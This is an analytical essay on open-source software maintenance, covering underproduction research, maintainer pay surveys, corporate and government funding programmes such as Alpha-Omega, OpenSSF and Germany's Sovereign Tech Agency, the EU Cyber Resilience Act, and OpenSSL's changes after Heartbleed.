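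Some closed reports are useful. A second report of the same flaw can reveal how dangerous it is, as happened with the memory-limit flaw. Others describe weaknesses that fall outside PHP's definition of a vulnerability but are still worth repairing. In September the Foundation used part of a grant to hire Daniel Scherzer for a short period to work on these weaknesses. Barron (2026), in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*, expects the repairs to prevent future reports, which would save the team from checking the same weaknesses repeatedly.

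The team also uses AI to test whether a reported attack works and to group reports that share a cause. A person still judges every report and writes or reviews every patch. The same people are also under pressure from a rise in proposed code changes. Barron told Reuters that PHP was receiving nearly twice as many as a year earlier, while the number of contributors had not doubled.

The curl maintainers responded to a similar load by refusing reports for a month, while the PHP Foundation added staff. A pause delays serious reports too, and one in August could have delayed Calif's report to PHP.

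Cloudflare's technology chief, Dane Knecht, expects AI models to keep finding similar flaws in widely used software. Some of the delay will come from outside the projects. According to Daubois, GitHub's reviews of security advisories now take weeks for some reports, and projects that depend on GitHub for CVE numbers may have to wait. PHP has been able to issue its own CVE numbers since 2019.

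## What surveys and repository data show about neglected software

OpenSSL, Log4j, xz and PHP became examples because something went wrong with them. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 important projects pay their maintainers badly, and 1% of projects have a disaster regardless of pay. Then 90 of the 100 disasters would involve badly paid maintainers, and anyone who studied only the disasters might conclude that low pay causes them. Testing whether it does also requires data on projects that had no disaster.

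Lists of fragile projects can have the same bias. A Reddit user checked who wrote each change to 23 core projects and found that 11 relied on one or two people, according to Linux Stans' *11 of 23 Core Open Source Projects Run on 1 or 2 People* (2026). The user chose the projects by hand, and xz is on the list. Anyone compiling such a list is likely to think first of projects already known for having one maintainer, so 11 out of 23 is a poor guide to open source in general.

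### Comparing importance with quality

Kaylea Champion and Benjamin Mako Hill avoided picking projects by hand. They call a piece of software "underproduced" when its quality is low for how important it is. The idea comes from research on Wikipedia, where volunteers also choose their own tasks and the most-read articles are not always the best. Champion and Hill (2021), in *Underproduction*, measured it in five steps:

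1. They collected comparable pieces of software, in this case 21,902 packages from Debian.
2. They ranked the packages by quality. Their measure was how quickly Debian's volunteers dealt with bugs, adjusted for how serious each bug was.
3. They ranked the same packages by importance, using the number of installations on 201,484 computers whose owners had agreed to share this information.
4. They chose a baseline in which the two rankings match, so that the most widely installed package is also the best maintained.
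5. They scored each package by its distance from that baseline. The score is the natural logarithm of the importance rank divided by the quality rank, where rank 1 is the lowest and 21,902 the highest.

A package with an importance rank of 20,000 and a quality rank of 2,000 scores ln(10), or about 2.3. A positive score means the package is worse than its popularity would warrant, and a negative score means it is better.

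Champion and Hill used repair speed rather than bug counts because counts of bugs and vulnerabilities rise with attention. OpenSSL, for example, had fewer recorded bugs before Heartbleed than after it. But two-thirds of the packages had ten bug reports or fewer, which makes their repair speed hard to estimate. So Champion and Hill called a package underproduced only if the whole range of plausible scores (a 95% credible interval) was above zero. At least 4,327 packages, about a fifth of the total, met this test.

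To check the measure, the researchers counted how often someone other than a package's official maintainer had to publish a new version, which Debian's developers treat as a sign of trouble. Their model predicts about 0.05 such uploads for a package that scores zero and about 0.5 for one that scores five, which is close to the worst score in Debian. They acknowledge that the check is not fully independent, because a package with slow repairs and many users would tend to attract outside help anyway.

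The 4,327 packages are neglected only in comparison with the rest of Debian. Some packages would rank low for their popularity even if all of them were excellent, and the method would miss all but the worst if every package were dreadful. It therefore can't show whether open source as a whole gets too little maintenance.

The measure also mostly reflects the work of Debian's volunteers, who package software that other people write. Champion and Hill counted a bug as closed once a Debian volunteer had forwarded it to the software's developers. A package could therefore score well even if its developer was as overworked as Lasse Collin and had not read the bug reports.

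The packages with the worst scores are also not the kind of software involved in the famous cases. Of the 30 most underproduced packages, 12 belonged to graphical desktop systems, and the most underproduced of all was a tool that manages a computer's power settings. Champion and Hill respond that these packages are on a great many machines, that other software relies on them, and that some of their open bugs are very serious. Even so, slow repairs to a power manager are weak evidence about where a flaw like Heartbleed will next appear.

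### Whether more contributors mean better upkeep

In *Sources of Underproduction in Open Source Software*, Champion and Hill (2024) then used 6,551 packages from the earlier data to study what underproduced packages have in common. Older packages were more likely to be underproduced, and in their simplest model each extra year in Debian was associated with about 15% higher odds. Packages in older programming languages were also more likely to be underproduced, although package age mattered less for them.

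Champion and Hill expected packages with more contributors to be in better condition, but found the opposite. In their model with the most factors, each additional person who had published versions of a package was associated with about 20% higher odds of underproduction. Having an official team made no clear difference. The people dealing with bugs in underproduced packages were also unusually well connected within Debian, which the researchers take as a sign that these people may be spread too thinly.

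Extra people don't necessarily cause neglect. A troublesome package probably attracts helpers, and a difficult one needs more of them from the start. Champion and Hill compared packages at a single point in time, so they couldn't tell whether the helpers arrived before or after the trouble.

The findings suggest that the best arrangement may be one dedicated person who looks after few other packages. But such a package has a truck factor of one, the worst possible score. Both views could be right, since one committed person may repair bugs quickly for years and then fall ill.

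### What it would cost to replace open source

Another common argument compares what open-source software is worth with what its developers receive. The best-known estimates come from *The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, which the Linux Foundation sponsored. They combined two sources to find out which packages companies use, as The Decoder's *Study open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation* explains. The Linux Foundation's Census II records open-source code inside companies' products, and data from the firm BuiltWith cover code on their public websites.

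Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, sets out the three thought experiments behind their figures:

| If today's packages disappeared and... | Estimate |
|---|---|
| programmers rewrote each one once | $4.15 billion |
| every company rewrote each one it uses | $8.8 trillion |
| a single firm rewrote them and charged for them | $177 million |

The first estimate uses a standard formula for the labour a program requires. For the second, Hoffmann and his co-authors multiplied each package's cost by the number of companies using it. The second estimate is about 2,100 times larger because it counts the same code once for each company. Companies spent around $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, and the paper adds the second estimate, $8.8 trillion, to reach its widely repeated claim that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much without open source.

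Companies would never actually spend the $8.8 trillion, which assumes that each would write its own replacement for the open-source software it uses. Suppose a library costs $100,000 to write and 5,000 companies use it. If each wrote its own, they would spend $500 million. But one of them could write it and recover its costs by selling copies to the rest for about $20 each. Companies could also share the work, or do without a library worth less to them than it would cost to rewrite. Whitacre makes the same objection, arguing that vendors would supply replacements if open source vanished.

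Whitacre prefers the $177 million estimate, which the working paper puts in an appendix, and concludes that companies would spend almost nothing extra. That overcorrects, because a seller who had to write all the packages would need to recover something like the full $4.15 billion. Whitacre was then working for Sentry, which campaigns for firms to pay maintainers, so this criticism did not obviously suit his employer.

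None of the three figures measures underfunding. A mature library might cost millions to rewrite but take only a few hours a week to maintain. Under the Samuelson condition, the right amount of upkeep depends on how much users would gain from one more hour of it, which can be little even for software worth trillions.

In its coverage of the paper, The Decoder puts the number of developers at the foundation of open-source software at nearly 3,000. Whitacre had assumed that a sustainable open-source community would need 10,000 to 100,000 engineers, but after reading the paper he thought he was probably wrong by a factor of ten.

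### What maintainers report about pay and quitting

The most detailed surveys of maintainers' pay come from Tidelift, which has a commercial interest in the answers. *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* reports on its third survey, which more than 400 maintainers answered in mid-2024. The 60% share was the same as in 2023. In the 2023 survey, only 13% described themselves as professionals who earned most or all of their income from maintenance.

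Money from the people who use the software was rare. *Survey Finds Compensation Drives Better Open Source Software Security Behavior* gives the share of maintainers who received income from each of these sources:

- **Tidelift:** 19%
- **Companies other than their employer:** 5%
- **Individual donors:** 5%
- **Open-source foundations:** 3%
- **Governments and other public bodies:** 1%

Tidelift cannot be paying close to a fifth of the world's maintainers, so its survey sample leans heavily towards people it already knew. The survey therefore probably understates the share of maintainers who are unpaid. On the other hand, people who are unhappy about money may be more likely to answer a survey about it.

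About 60% of maintainers in the 2024 survey had quit a project or considered quitting. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* splits what appears to be the 2023 figure of 58% into 22% who had quit at least one project and 36% who had only considered it. The distinction matters because many people in any job think about leaving. The survey also missed anyone who had given up maintenance, so the share who quit could be higher.

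Their most common reasons were other priorities in life and work (54%), loss of interest (51%) and burnout (44%). Low pay came fourth at 38%, up from 32% in the previous survey. Money could help with some of the other reasons, but it is unlikely to revive much interest in a project that has become dull.

Burnout is also common among programmers in general. It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away* cites a 2023 survey in which 73% of 26,348 developers had experienced it at some point. The article covers Sentry-funded research by Miranda Heath, who drew on earlier studies, 57 texts from open-source communities and seven interviews. The interviews can help explain how exhaustion develops, but seven are far too few to show how common it is or how much of it comes from working without pay.

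### How much companies already contribute

Funders provide the strongest evidence against a general shortage of money. In the *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report*, by GitHub, the Linux Foundation and Harvard University, 159 organisations reported contributing $1.7 billion a year to open source. From this, the report estimates that all organisations together contribute $7.7 billion a year. That is almost twice what Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimate it would cost to write the most widely used packages from scratch, although the $7.7 billion covers much more software.

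About $6 billion of the $7.7 billion estimate is extrapolated to organisations that did not respond. The Linux Foundation's *2024 Open Source Software Funding Survey* (2024) invited responses from people with a solid understanding of their organisation's involvement in open source. Companies that employ such people probably contribute more than most. Respondents also knew more about their organisations' cash donations than about other contributions, according to The DropTimes' *Organizations Invest $7.7 Billion Annually in Open Source Software, Survey Finds*. This is a serious weakness, because 86% of the total is the labour of employees and contractors and only 14% is cash.

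Contributions vary enormously between companies. ITPro's *The open source industry is booming as firms invest billions in ecosystem* gives a median of $520,600 a year, while the mean is about $10.7 million ($1.7 billion across 159 respondents). If the median covers the same respondents, the lower half gave at most about $41 million in total, less than 3% of the $1.7 billion. A few very large companies must provide most of the rest, which fits the private-provision model.

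### Whether the shortage is in the total or its distribution

At an assumed cost of $150,000 per engineer, the labour portion of the $7.7 billion estimate would pay for about 44,000 full-time engineers. Even if the true figure were a quarter of that, it would be several times the nearly 3,000 developers in the Harvard paper. The total therefore looks large enough to give every important library a paid maintainer, and it is more plausible that the labour goes to other things.

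Staff time is especially hard to redirect. The estimate counts all the hours an engineer spends making Linux work on their employer's new chips as a contribution to open source, but those hours don't help a compression library. Companies could give less in total and still do more good if some of it went to the neglected projects they all use. They would first have to agree on who pays, which is the free-rider problem again.

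Some foundations that host open-source projects see little improvement. In a joint statement, the Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free*, they write that most maintainers of critical projects still get little or no sustained support. The foundations were asking for money themselves, so their assessment is not neutral, but it is compatible with billions in corporate spending on open source. Tidelift's figures are also compatible with that spending, and they show that hardly any maintainers received money from companies that didn't employ them.

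The distribution of money looks like the larger problem, though this conclusion is tentative. A record of how many paid hours each widely used project receives, and how those hours are used, would make it firmer.

Companies that use the software also cause some of the delay in repairs. In the summer of 2026, the Linux Foundation surveyed 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. In OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), Abby Kearns, who runs one of the survey's sponsors, reports that 83% were concerned about keeping up with component updates and 44% felt prepared to do so. Respondents' most common reason for postponing a fix was the risk of breaking something (28%), ahead of lack of time (22%). Giving maintainers more money would not directly solve either problem.

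### Why these data can't link low pay to poor security

Tidelift's 2024 survey can't by itself establish that pay "drives" better security behaviour, although the title of the article about it makes that claim. Maintainers may follow more security practices because pay gives them the time, or companies may prefer to pay projects that already follow them. Projects that follow more of these practices also don't necessarily have fewer dangerous flaws.

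The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because companies tend to support large, exposed projects, where more researchers look for vulnerabilities. Champion and Hill have no data on pay, so their study does not solve this problem, and they stress that their results are only correlations.

A better study would take a random sample of widely used projects, record how much paid time each receives, and have the same reviewers search all of them equally hard for flaws. Even drawing the sample would be difficult. The vast majority of open-source applications come without a list of their components, according to Zorz. Vlad Miricioiu, who worked on a scheme that asks companies to pay maintainers, says in RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026) that companies often asked him which projects they depended on. He scanned their software to find out but kept finding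 gaps, because a program can contain compiled copies of other people's code that no list mentions. He also had trouble telling which of the projects he found still had a maintainer.

Counting code changes, a common way to estimate how much work a project gets, is also becoming less reliable. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 repositories behind the most-depended-on packages. The share of changes that credited an AI tool rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026, and the true share is probably higher because not everyone discloses AI use. A project can now record many more changes without anyone spending more time checking them.

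## What the funding programmes paid for

Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the recent AI-assisted reports each prompted companies or governments to promise money for open-source security. Programmes can spend much less than was promised. They fund work such as audits and repairs, but only some of it prevents harm, because not every flaw would have been exploited if left unrepaired. Pledges are easy to find in press releases, but full accounts of spending are harder to find, and estimates of the harm avoided are rare.

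### The Core Infrastructure Initiative

The Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative on 24 April 2014, 17 days after the Heartbleed fix came out. Its founding companies each promised $100,000 a year for three years, totalling at least $3.9 million, as O'Neill reported in the Daily Dot. Five more companies joined in May, and eWEEK put the total at $5.4 million by the end of that month, which matches five more pledges of the same size. By 2015 commitments had barely grown, to roughly $5.5 million over three years, according to eWEEK (2015), or about $1.8 million a year from at least 17 large companies.

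On 29 May 2014 the Linux Foundation (2014) named OpenSSL, the login software OpenSSH, and the Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks in step, as the first recipients. OpenSSL got the salaries of two full-time developers, and a separate group, the Open Crypto Audit Project, got money to audit its code. This funding was well targeted because it paid for the general upkeep and outside review that OpenSSL's earlier contracts had left out. But Steve Marquess had asked for at least six full-time developers, and OpenSSL was then the most famous neglected project, so others could expect less. In June 2015 the Linux Foundation (2015) announced nearly $500,000 for three less famous projects.

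The Initiative's founders wanted to find weak projects before they failed, rather than raise money after each emergency. A committee of donors controlled the money, and an advisory board of security and open-source specialists suggested where it should go. The Linux Foundation's *Technology and Enterprise Leaders Combine Efforts to Improve Open Source Security* (2020) explains that the foundation merged the Initiative into a new industry body, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), in August 2020. The Log4Shell flaw was present in Log4j for the Initiative's entire existence.

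### The plan for $150 million

Log4Shell led to a much bigger proposal. The White House held a meeting on open-source security in January 2022, and in May the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF presented *The Open Source Software Security Mobilization Plan* (2022) to about 100 officials, executives and developers in Washington. The plan called for about $150 million over two years, according to the Linux Foundation.

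The plan's ten strands of work included an emergency team to help projects respond to serious flaws, public risk ratings for at least 10,000 components, and the replacement of code in languages such as C that allow memory errors (Whiting, 2022, *Open Source Software Security*). Outside reviewers would also audit up to 200 of the most critical components every year. A yearly audit could have met the need to recheck old code as new attacks appeared. But Log4j ranked 252nd by downloads in autumn 2021, so a list of the top 200 by downloads would have left it out.

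Companies pledged $30 million on the day, including $10 million from Amazon Web Services and $5 million from Microsoft. In TechTarget's *OpenSSF GM talks funding, legal software supply chain issues* (2023), Brian Behlendorf, who then ran OpenSSF, explained that the $30 million consisted of promises from existing members, not cash. The $150 million was a goal that experts had worked out in about three weeks, and he compared the plan to an entrepreneur's first business plan. He had hoped that insurers and other new donors would join in, but by early 2023 OpenSSF had not reached the goal.

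Behlendorf could point to much less in cash. OpenSSF had raised $7.5 million in 2022 for Alpha-Omega, its programme of security grants, and Alpha-Omega had granted about $2 million. Some of the $7.5 million was not a response to the plan, because Google and Microsoft had started Alpha-Omega with $5 million in February, three months earlier. However, the cash figures leave out engineers' time and free services, which made up part of the pledges.

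Some of that time was lost too. Aeva Black, who led open-source security for two years at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told Cybersecurity Dive in 2025 that the companies' commitments had "not materialized at the amount promised". Black said several companies moved their open-source security staff to AI work after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Microsoft did not dispute this account but said it was still deeply involved, and Google said it still invested heavily. David Nalley, by then at AWS, said Amazon was spending more than it had just after Log4Shell. Black said the US government was not keeping its August 2024 promise of $11 million either.

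One useful result of the effort was Sigstore, a free service that lets developers sign their releases so users can check that nobody has tampered with them. But Nalley said that many of the programs his team helped rewrite in safer languages did not catch on. Linux distributions complained that the new version of sudo, a tool that gives users administrator rights, had too many dependencies, so the team had to redo it.

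### Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF's results

Alpha-Omega now has an annual budget of over $7 million. The "Alpha" half of the original design paid for security staff at the foundations behind large projects, such as Python and Node.js. The "Omega" half was meant to scan the 10,000 most important projects for flaws and help repair them. Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists AWS, Google and Microsoft as its funders. By 2026 the programme had eight funders, all of them cloud, software or AI businesses except the bank Citi. This fits the prediction that the users with the largest stakes pay for upkeep, while millions of smaller users don't.

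By March 2026 Alpha-Omega had made more than 70 grants totalling over $20 million, an average of a little under $300,000 each. AWS writes that the grants pay for full-time security engineers, audits and better release tools.

OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* gives more detail for one year:

| Result in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants to 14 critical projects | $5.8 million |
| Grants to OpenSSF's own technical work | $663,248 |
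| Audits and similar engagements | more than 60 |
| Vulnerabilities repaired | 52 |
| New automated testing set-ups | 5 |
| Enrolments in free courses | nearly 20,000 |

The $5.8 million came from Alpha-Omega (OpenSSF, 2026), so adding Alpha-Omega's spending to OpenSSF's would count it twice. The smaller sum went to 14 initiatives within OpenSSF, up from five initiatives and $100,000 in 2024. Six of the 14 worked on SLSA, a set of rules for proving how a program was built, and the xz attacker relied on the absence of such proof.

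The cost per repaired vulnerability, about $110,000 ($5.8 million divided by 52), is a poor measure of the grants' value. The grants also paid for staff and tools that may prevent flaws for years, and the 52 repaired flaws could include one as dangerous as Heartbleed, or none. Enrolment figures don't show how many people finished a course or wrote safer code afterwards. One of the two most popular courses, with 5,539 enrolments by late October 2025, covered the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

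OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega probably helped small projects most by improving the registries where programmers publish packages. In 2025 three large registries introduced "trusted publishing", which lets a project release software automatically without storing a long-lived password that attackers could steal. A hobbyist can use it without applying for a grant. But it protects a project only if the project disables the older way of publishing, which the Axios attackers used.

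Grants can also pay people to handle incoming reports. In October 2026 Alpha-Omega said a grant had helped Drupal, a widely used system for running websites, publish 256 security advisories in five months. Alpha-Omega had also recently paid for audits of Mbed-TLS, an encryption library, and vLLM, which runs AI models. Such audits may not have a lasting effect. One grantee that worked with Python projects wrote in Alpha-Omega (2025) that a single audit is useful but auditing has to become regular, and that maintainers often ignore reports from automated tools.

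### AI companies as donors and toolmakers

On 17 March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF to help maintainers deal with AI-generated reports. The donors were Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Since Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind, the money came from five corporate groups. The total is less than two years of Alpha-Omega's normal budget, and is enough to employ about 83 engineers for a year at $150,000 each.

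These companies also sell AI tools that can search code for flaws, so they are paying to reduce a workload that their own products help create. The Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman said in the announcement that grants alone would not solve "the problem that AI tools are causing today". He wanted OpenSSF's staff to help projects sort through the reports. One could compare the companies to a polluter paying for some of the clean-up, although they chose the amount.

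Some donors have since supplied labour as well as money. In June OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, in which engineers use OpenAI's models to find flaws, check every finding by hand and write patches. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) lists curl, Python and the Go programming language among the first participants. The engineers first agree with each project on what help it wants, and maintainers decide which patches to accept.

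In the first week the engineers sent 64 proposed code changes and 51 public issue reports to 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). OpenAI counted hundreds of security issues and dozens of accepted patches. It also reported that the engineers built a complete automated testing lab in less than a day, which Trail of Bits estimated would normally take at least several weeks. The engineers still had to check every finding by hand, because the models produced many false alarms. HackerOne's *Patch the Planet* measures success by the amount of risk removed rather than the number of reports, which is a better goal but much harder to count. Calif, another partner, has already found at least one serious danger, the working PHP attack, during an audit that OpenAI supported.

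GitHub and Microsoft tested a similar method on six projects, including the image-editing tool ImageMagick and the networking library Netty. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, and 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) describe the steps:

1. A Microsoft AI model scanned the projects and produced thousands of possible flaws.
2. GitHub's security staff removed duplicates.
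3. Seven Microsoft researchers confirmed the remaining flaws and worked out how to repair them, spending about two days on each project.
4. They sent the maintainers 99 private reports.
5. By 15 November 2026 the maintainers had repaired 55 of the flaws, and 14 of those repairs were in official releases.

An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding one security report used to take between 30 minutes and an hour. At that rate, every thousand unfiltered findings would have taken maintainers 500 to 1,000 hours before they repaired anything, so the filtering probably saved far more labour than it used. Even after filtering, most users were still waiting in mid-November for 85 of the 99 repairs, which maintainers had either not made or not yet released.

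The six projects had all taken part in GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, which trains maintainers in security, so they may have been unusually well prepared. Microsoft also gained from the test. According to Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026), findings from the same scanning system appear in a security product that GitHub sells, and Microsoft announced a new security model alongside the pilot's results. OpenAI gives participating maintainers subscriptions and credits for its own products. Credits can save maintainers time, but they don't pay a salary and they encourage projects to depend on the donor's tools.

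Public money has also paid for AI tools that find and repair software flaws. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition for such tools that ended in August 2025. OpenSSF reports that the entrants' systems found 54 flaws the organisers had planted and correctly repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and repaired 11. The seven finalists released their systems as open source, so projects can use them without buying them from a vendor.

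Other companies sell the repairs. In October 2026 Red Hat opened its Lightwell service to all its customers and reported that the project had dealt with 400 vulnerabilities in open-source software (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*). Paying customers give Red Hat a steady reason to do the work. Everyone else benefits only if the repairs also reach the original projects and their maintainers have time to review them.

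### The Sovereign Tech Agency

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency signs contracts with maintainers that start at €50,000 and last 6 to 24 months. Ruohonen and colleagues looked at the 44 grants listed on the agency's website in late November 2024 and found that 84% were for two years. They compared these with 24 grants listed under OpenSSF, which appear to be mainly Alpha-Omega's. The average grant across both funders seems to have been a little under €400,000. The researchers wrote "four thousand euros", but they also wrote that the average would pay about six engineers for a year, which only the larger figure could cover.

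They sorted the grants by purpose, and a grant could have up to three purposes:

| Purpose | Sovereign Tech Agency (44 grants) | OpenSSF (24 grants) |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 19 | 23 |
| Keeping the project going | 18 | 1 |
| New features | 14 | 3 |
| Testing and repairing bugs | 13 | 11 |
| Better development processes | 1 | 13 |

The German agency was much more willing to pay for ordinary upkeep. OpenSSF concentrated on security, and 11 of its grants included audits, some by security companies. Unlike an audit, a two-year contract gives somebody time to fix a project's problems as well as find them. Still, almost a third of the German grants paid for new features. Some of these improved security, but maintainers and funders may also find a feature easier to describe in an application than two years of answering bug reports.

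The agency has responded to past disasters and looked for possible future ones. It began paying three Log4j maintainers in 2023, about two years after Log4Shell. It also paid for the 2024 PHP audit and for work on Logback, another Java logging library, which runs on billions of servers, computers and phones.

These records list what the agency bought, but they don't show what would have happened without its funding. Ruohonen and colleagues found nothing on its website about whether it evaluates projects after they finish. OpenSSF admitted in 2023 that its own evaluation was "largely anecdotal". Outside researchers have since tried to estimate how the German funding affected the projects that received it.

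### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes legal duties instead of offering grants. It applies to firms that sell software, or devices containing software, in the EU. They may not ship a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, including any in its open-source components. They must keep a list of the product's components and show it to the authorities on request. A firm that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell its maintainers and share any fix it has written.

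The Act came into force on 10 December 2024. As adopted, it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026 and to meet most of the other requirements from 11 December 2027.

Volunteers who publish code without selling it have no such duties. The Act creates a separate category, the "open-source software steward", for foundations and similar bodies that support software meant for commercial use. A steward must have a policy for secure development and for handling vulnerabilities, and must cooperate with the authorities, but does not have to supply component lists. These duties are much lighter than Behlendorf feared in early 2023, when he thought the draft could force projects to pay for outside audits just for publishing code.

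The Act should make firms care more about the components they use, but it doesn't require them to pay for maintenance. In the earlier model of 1,000 equal users, suppose the risk of penalties makes upkeep worth ten times as much to each firm. When each firm decides alone, their total spending rises from 400 to 4,000 euros, but the efficient amount rises from 400,000 to four million, so the project still gets only a thousandth of what its users would jointly want.

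Firms can also comply without helping the original project, by repairing their own copies, buying a service like Red Hat's, or replacing a component. Some will send the maintainers questionnaires, as firms have already done to Daniel Stenberg. The duty to report flaws will bring maintainers useful information but also more reports to check. Ruohonen and colleagues add that the EU's own funds for helping organisations comply seem to exclude open-source projects, so grants from OpenSSF and the German agency have partly filled a gap that the legislators left.

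### How funders choose, and how long the money lasts

Funders don't agree on what makes a project critical. OpenSSF's working group on critical projects looks at popularity and at how many other programs depend on a project. The Sovereign Tech Agency also considers the public interest, whether the planned work is feasible and the applicants' skills. Software that directs traffic between internet networks can be essential even though few other programs include it, so a ranking by dependencies would underrate it. The agency's broader criteria allow for such cases but leave more to judgement. Ruohonen and colleagues question a grant of €450,000 to improve the documentation of a JavaScript library. They also point out that OpenSSF has funded the Linux kernel, which has close ties to OpenSSF's parent, the Linux Foundation.

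Small projects have the most trouble getting on any list. Nalley told Cybersecurity Dive that one or two volunteers may be responsible for software that supports the whole internet, and that funders still needed to invest in such projects. GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund supports smaller projects than most funds do. It began in November 2024 with a three-week course for maintainers, as GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* (2025) explains. By February 2026 it had spent $1.38 million on 138 projects with 219 maintainers, who had published 191 new CVEs, according to GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026).

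That works out at $10,000 per project, the sum Bellini (2026) also gives in *What I learned securing Sniffnet with the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund*. It would pay an engineer earning $150,000 a year for about three and a half weeks, roughly the length of the course. The fund can therefore teach a maintainer to set up better defences but can't pay for the years of upkeep that follow. GitHub later promised the fund a further $5.5 million, though GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* describes this as a mixture of money and credits for Microsoft's cloud service.

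Behlendorf expected the large foundations to start paying for their own security teams once they had seen the benefits. Four years after its first grants, Alpha-Omega was still funding engineers at several of these foundations. Some may take over the cost eventually, but few have much money to spare. The Apache Software Foundation, which took in about $2.4 million in 2024, started a $10 million appeal for AI-related work in April 2026 with an initial donation of $1.75 million. A foundation can hire people quickly with a gift of that size, but it will have to let them go if it cannot replace the money.

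The Open Source Endowment, which the investor Konstantin Vinogradov founded in 2025, is an attempt to avoid this problem. It invests donations and plans to spend only the returns. FOSS Force (2026) notes that the endowment will probably have to make up any investment losses before it can pay out more. At a 5% annual return, employing one engineer at $150,000 a year would take an endowment of $3 million, and covering Alpha-Omega's yearly budget would take at least $140 million.

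The work has grown faster than any of these funds. By 29 October 2026, the public catalogue held 88,601 CVEs for the year, up 125% on the same date in 2025, according to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*. Node.js was among Alpha-Omega's first recipients in 2022, but Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers still do most of the security triage and patching for JavaScript software. Gascón's team at the OpenJS Foundation, which issues CVE numbers for many JavaScript projects, stopped all security work from 17 September to 6 October so that its members could rest. No emergency occurred during the break, and the team expects to take another around the end of the year.

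## Whether funding improves maintenance and security

Only a few studies have examined whether funding made software safer than it would otherwise have been. The simplest compares one project before and after its funding rose.

### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

In *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, Walden (2020) studied how OpenSSL changed after April 2014. For measures with monthly data, Walden fitted one trend line to the months before a chosen date and another to the months after, then estimated the jump between them. The other measures are simple counts.

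| Measure | Before Heartbleed | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes per month | about 46 | about 169 |
| People contributing per month | about 7 | about 21 |
| Automated tests | 42 | 152 |
| Vulnerabilities published per year | 4 | 30 in 2014–16, then 7 |
| Average severity, out of 10 | 5.6 | 5.3 in 2014–16, then 4.2 |

The developers also removed obsolete features, which shrank the program by about 11%, and simplified much of what remained. From July 2014 a core team member had to approve every change, and from 2017 two people had to. The team had reviewed the Heartbeat code, but before 2014 the project had no rule requiring approval.

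The rise in published vulnerabilities is probably good news, because nearly all of them were old flaws that people had finally found. Only five of the 91 published from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed. This doesn't prove that the new code was safer, because it was less than three years old and researchers had had little time to study it. From 2017 to 2019 the yearly count was about the same as in the four years before Heartbleed, but the flaws were less severe.

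A paid audit gave OpenSSL the kind of review it had lacked. Auditors examined version 1.1.1 before its release in 2018 and found two flaws that could have let attackers knock servers offline. The developers fixed both before anyone was using that version. Testing with malformed data also helped. It uncovered all 16 vulnerabilities whose records name a method of discovery, and Google's OSS-Fuzz found nine of them.

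Too much changed at once to say how much of OpenSSL's recovery after Heartbleed was due to funding. The Core Infrastructure Initiative paid for two full-time developers, and donations paid for two more. By December 2014 the team had grown from two main developers to 15 members. It had also met in person for the first time, written its first security policy and moved its work to GitHub, where outsiders could contribute more easily. Meanwhile, researchers were examining the code, and Google and the OpenBSD project had started rival versions.

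OpenSSL's big clean-up began in February 2015, once the team had grown and agreed on rules for the code. Salaries probably mattered there, because reformatting a whole library is dull work that no single user needs. A less famous project might gain less from the same money, since publicity also helped OpenSSL attract contributors. It had 554 after Heartbleed, up from 51 in all the years before, though 331 of them made only one change.

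### Whether funded projects have better security practices

*O$$ Security* (Meyers, Brackett and Scott, 2024), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, examined the 1,000 most popular Python packages and the 1,000 most popular npm packages at one point in time. A software tool checked each project for signs of funding from six sources, including Tidelift, the GitHub Sponsors donation scheme and the fundraising site Open Collective. The study then compared the projects' ratings on OpenSSF's Scorecard.

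Scorecard is a free program that inspects the public repository holding a project's code and history. It runs 18 checks, scores each from 0 to 10, and combines the scores in a weighted average (Zahan and Williams, 2025, *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*). Some checks test whether anyone reviews changes before accepting them, whether the project is still active, and whether it has a security policy. Scorecard can detect whether a review took place, but not whether the reviewer read the change carefully. Jia Tan's regular contributions would have helped xz look well maintained.

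The average ratings were as follows:

| Funding found | Python | npm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.17 | 4.30 |
| Any | 5.58 | 4.26 |
| GitHub Sponsors, individual developer | 5.52 | 4.31 |
| GitHub Sponsors, organisation | 6.01 | 5.68 |
| Tidelift | 6.55 | 4.34 |
| Open Collective | 6.36 | 5.42 |

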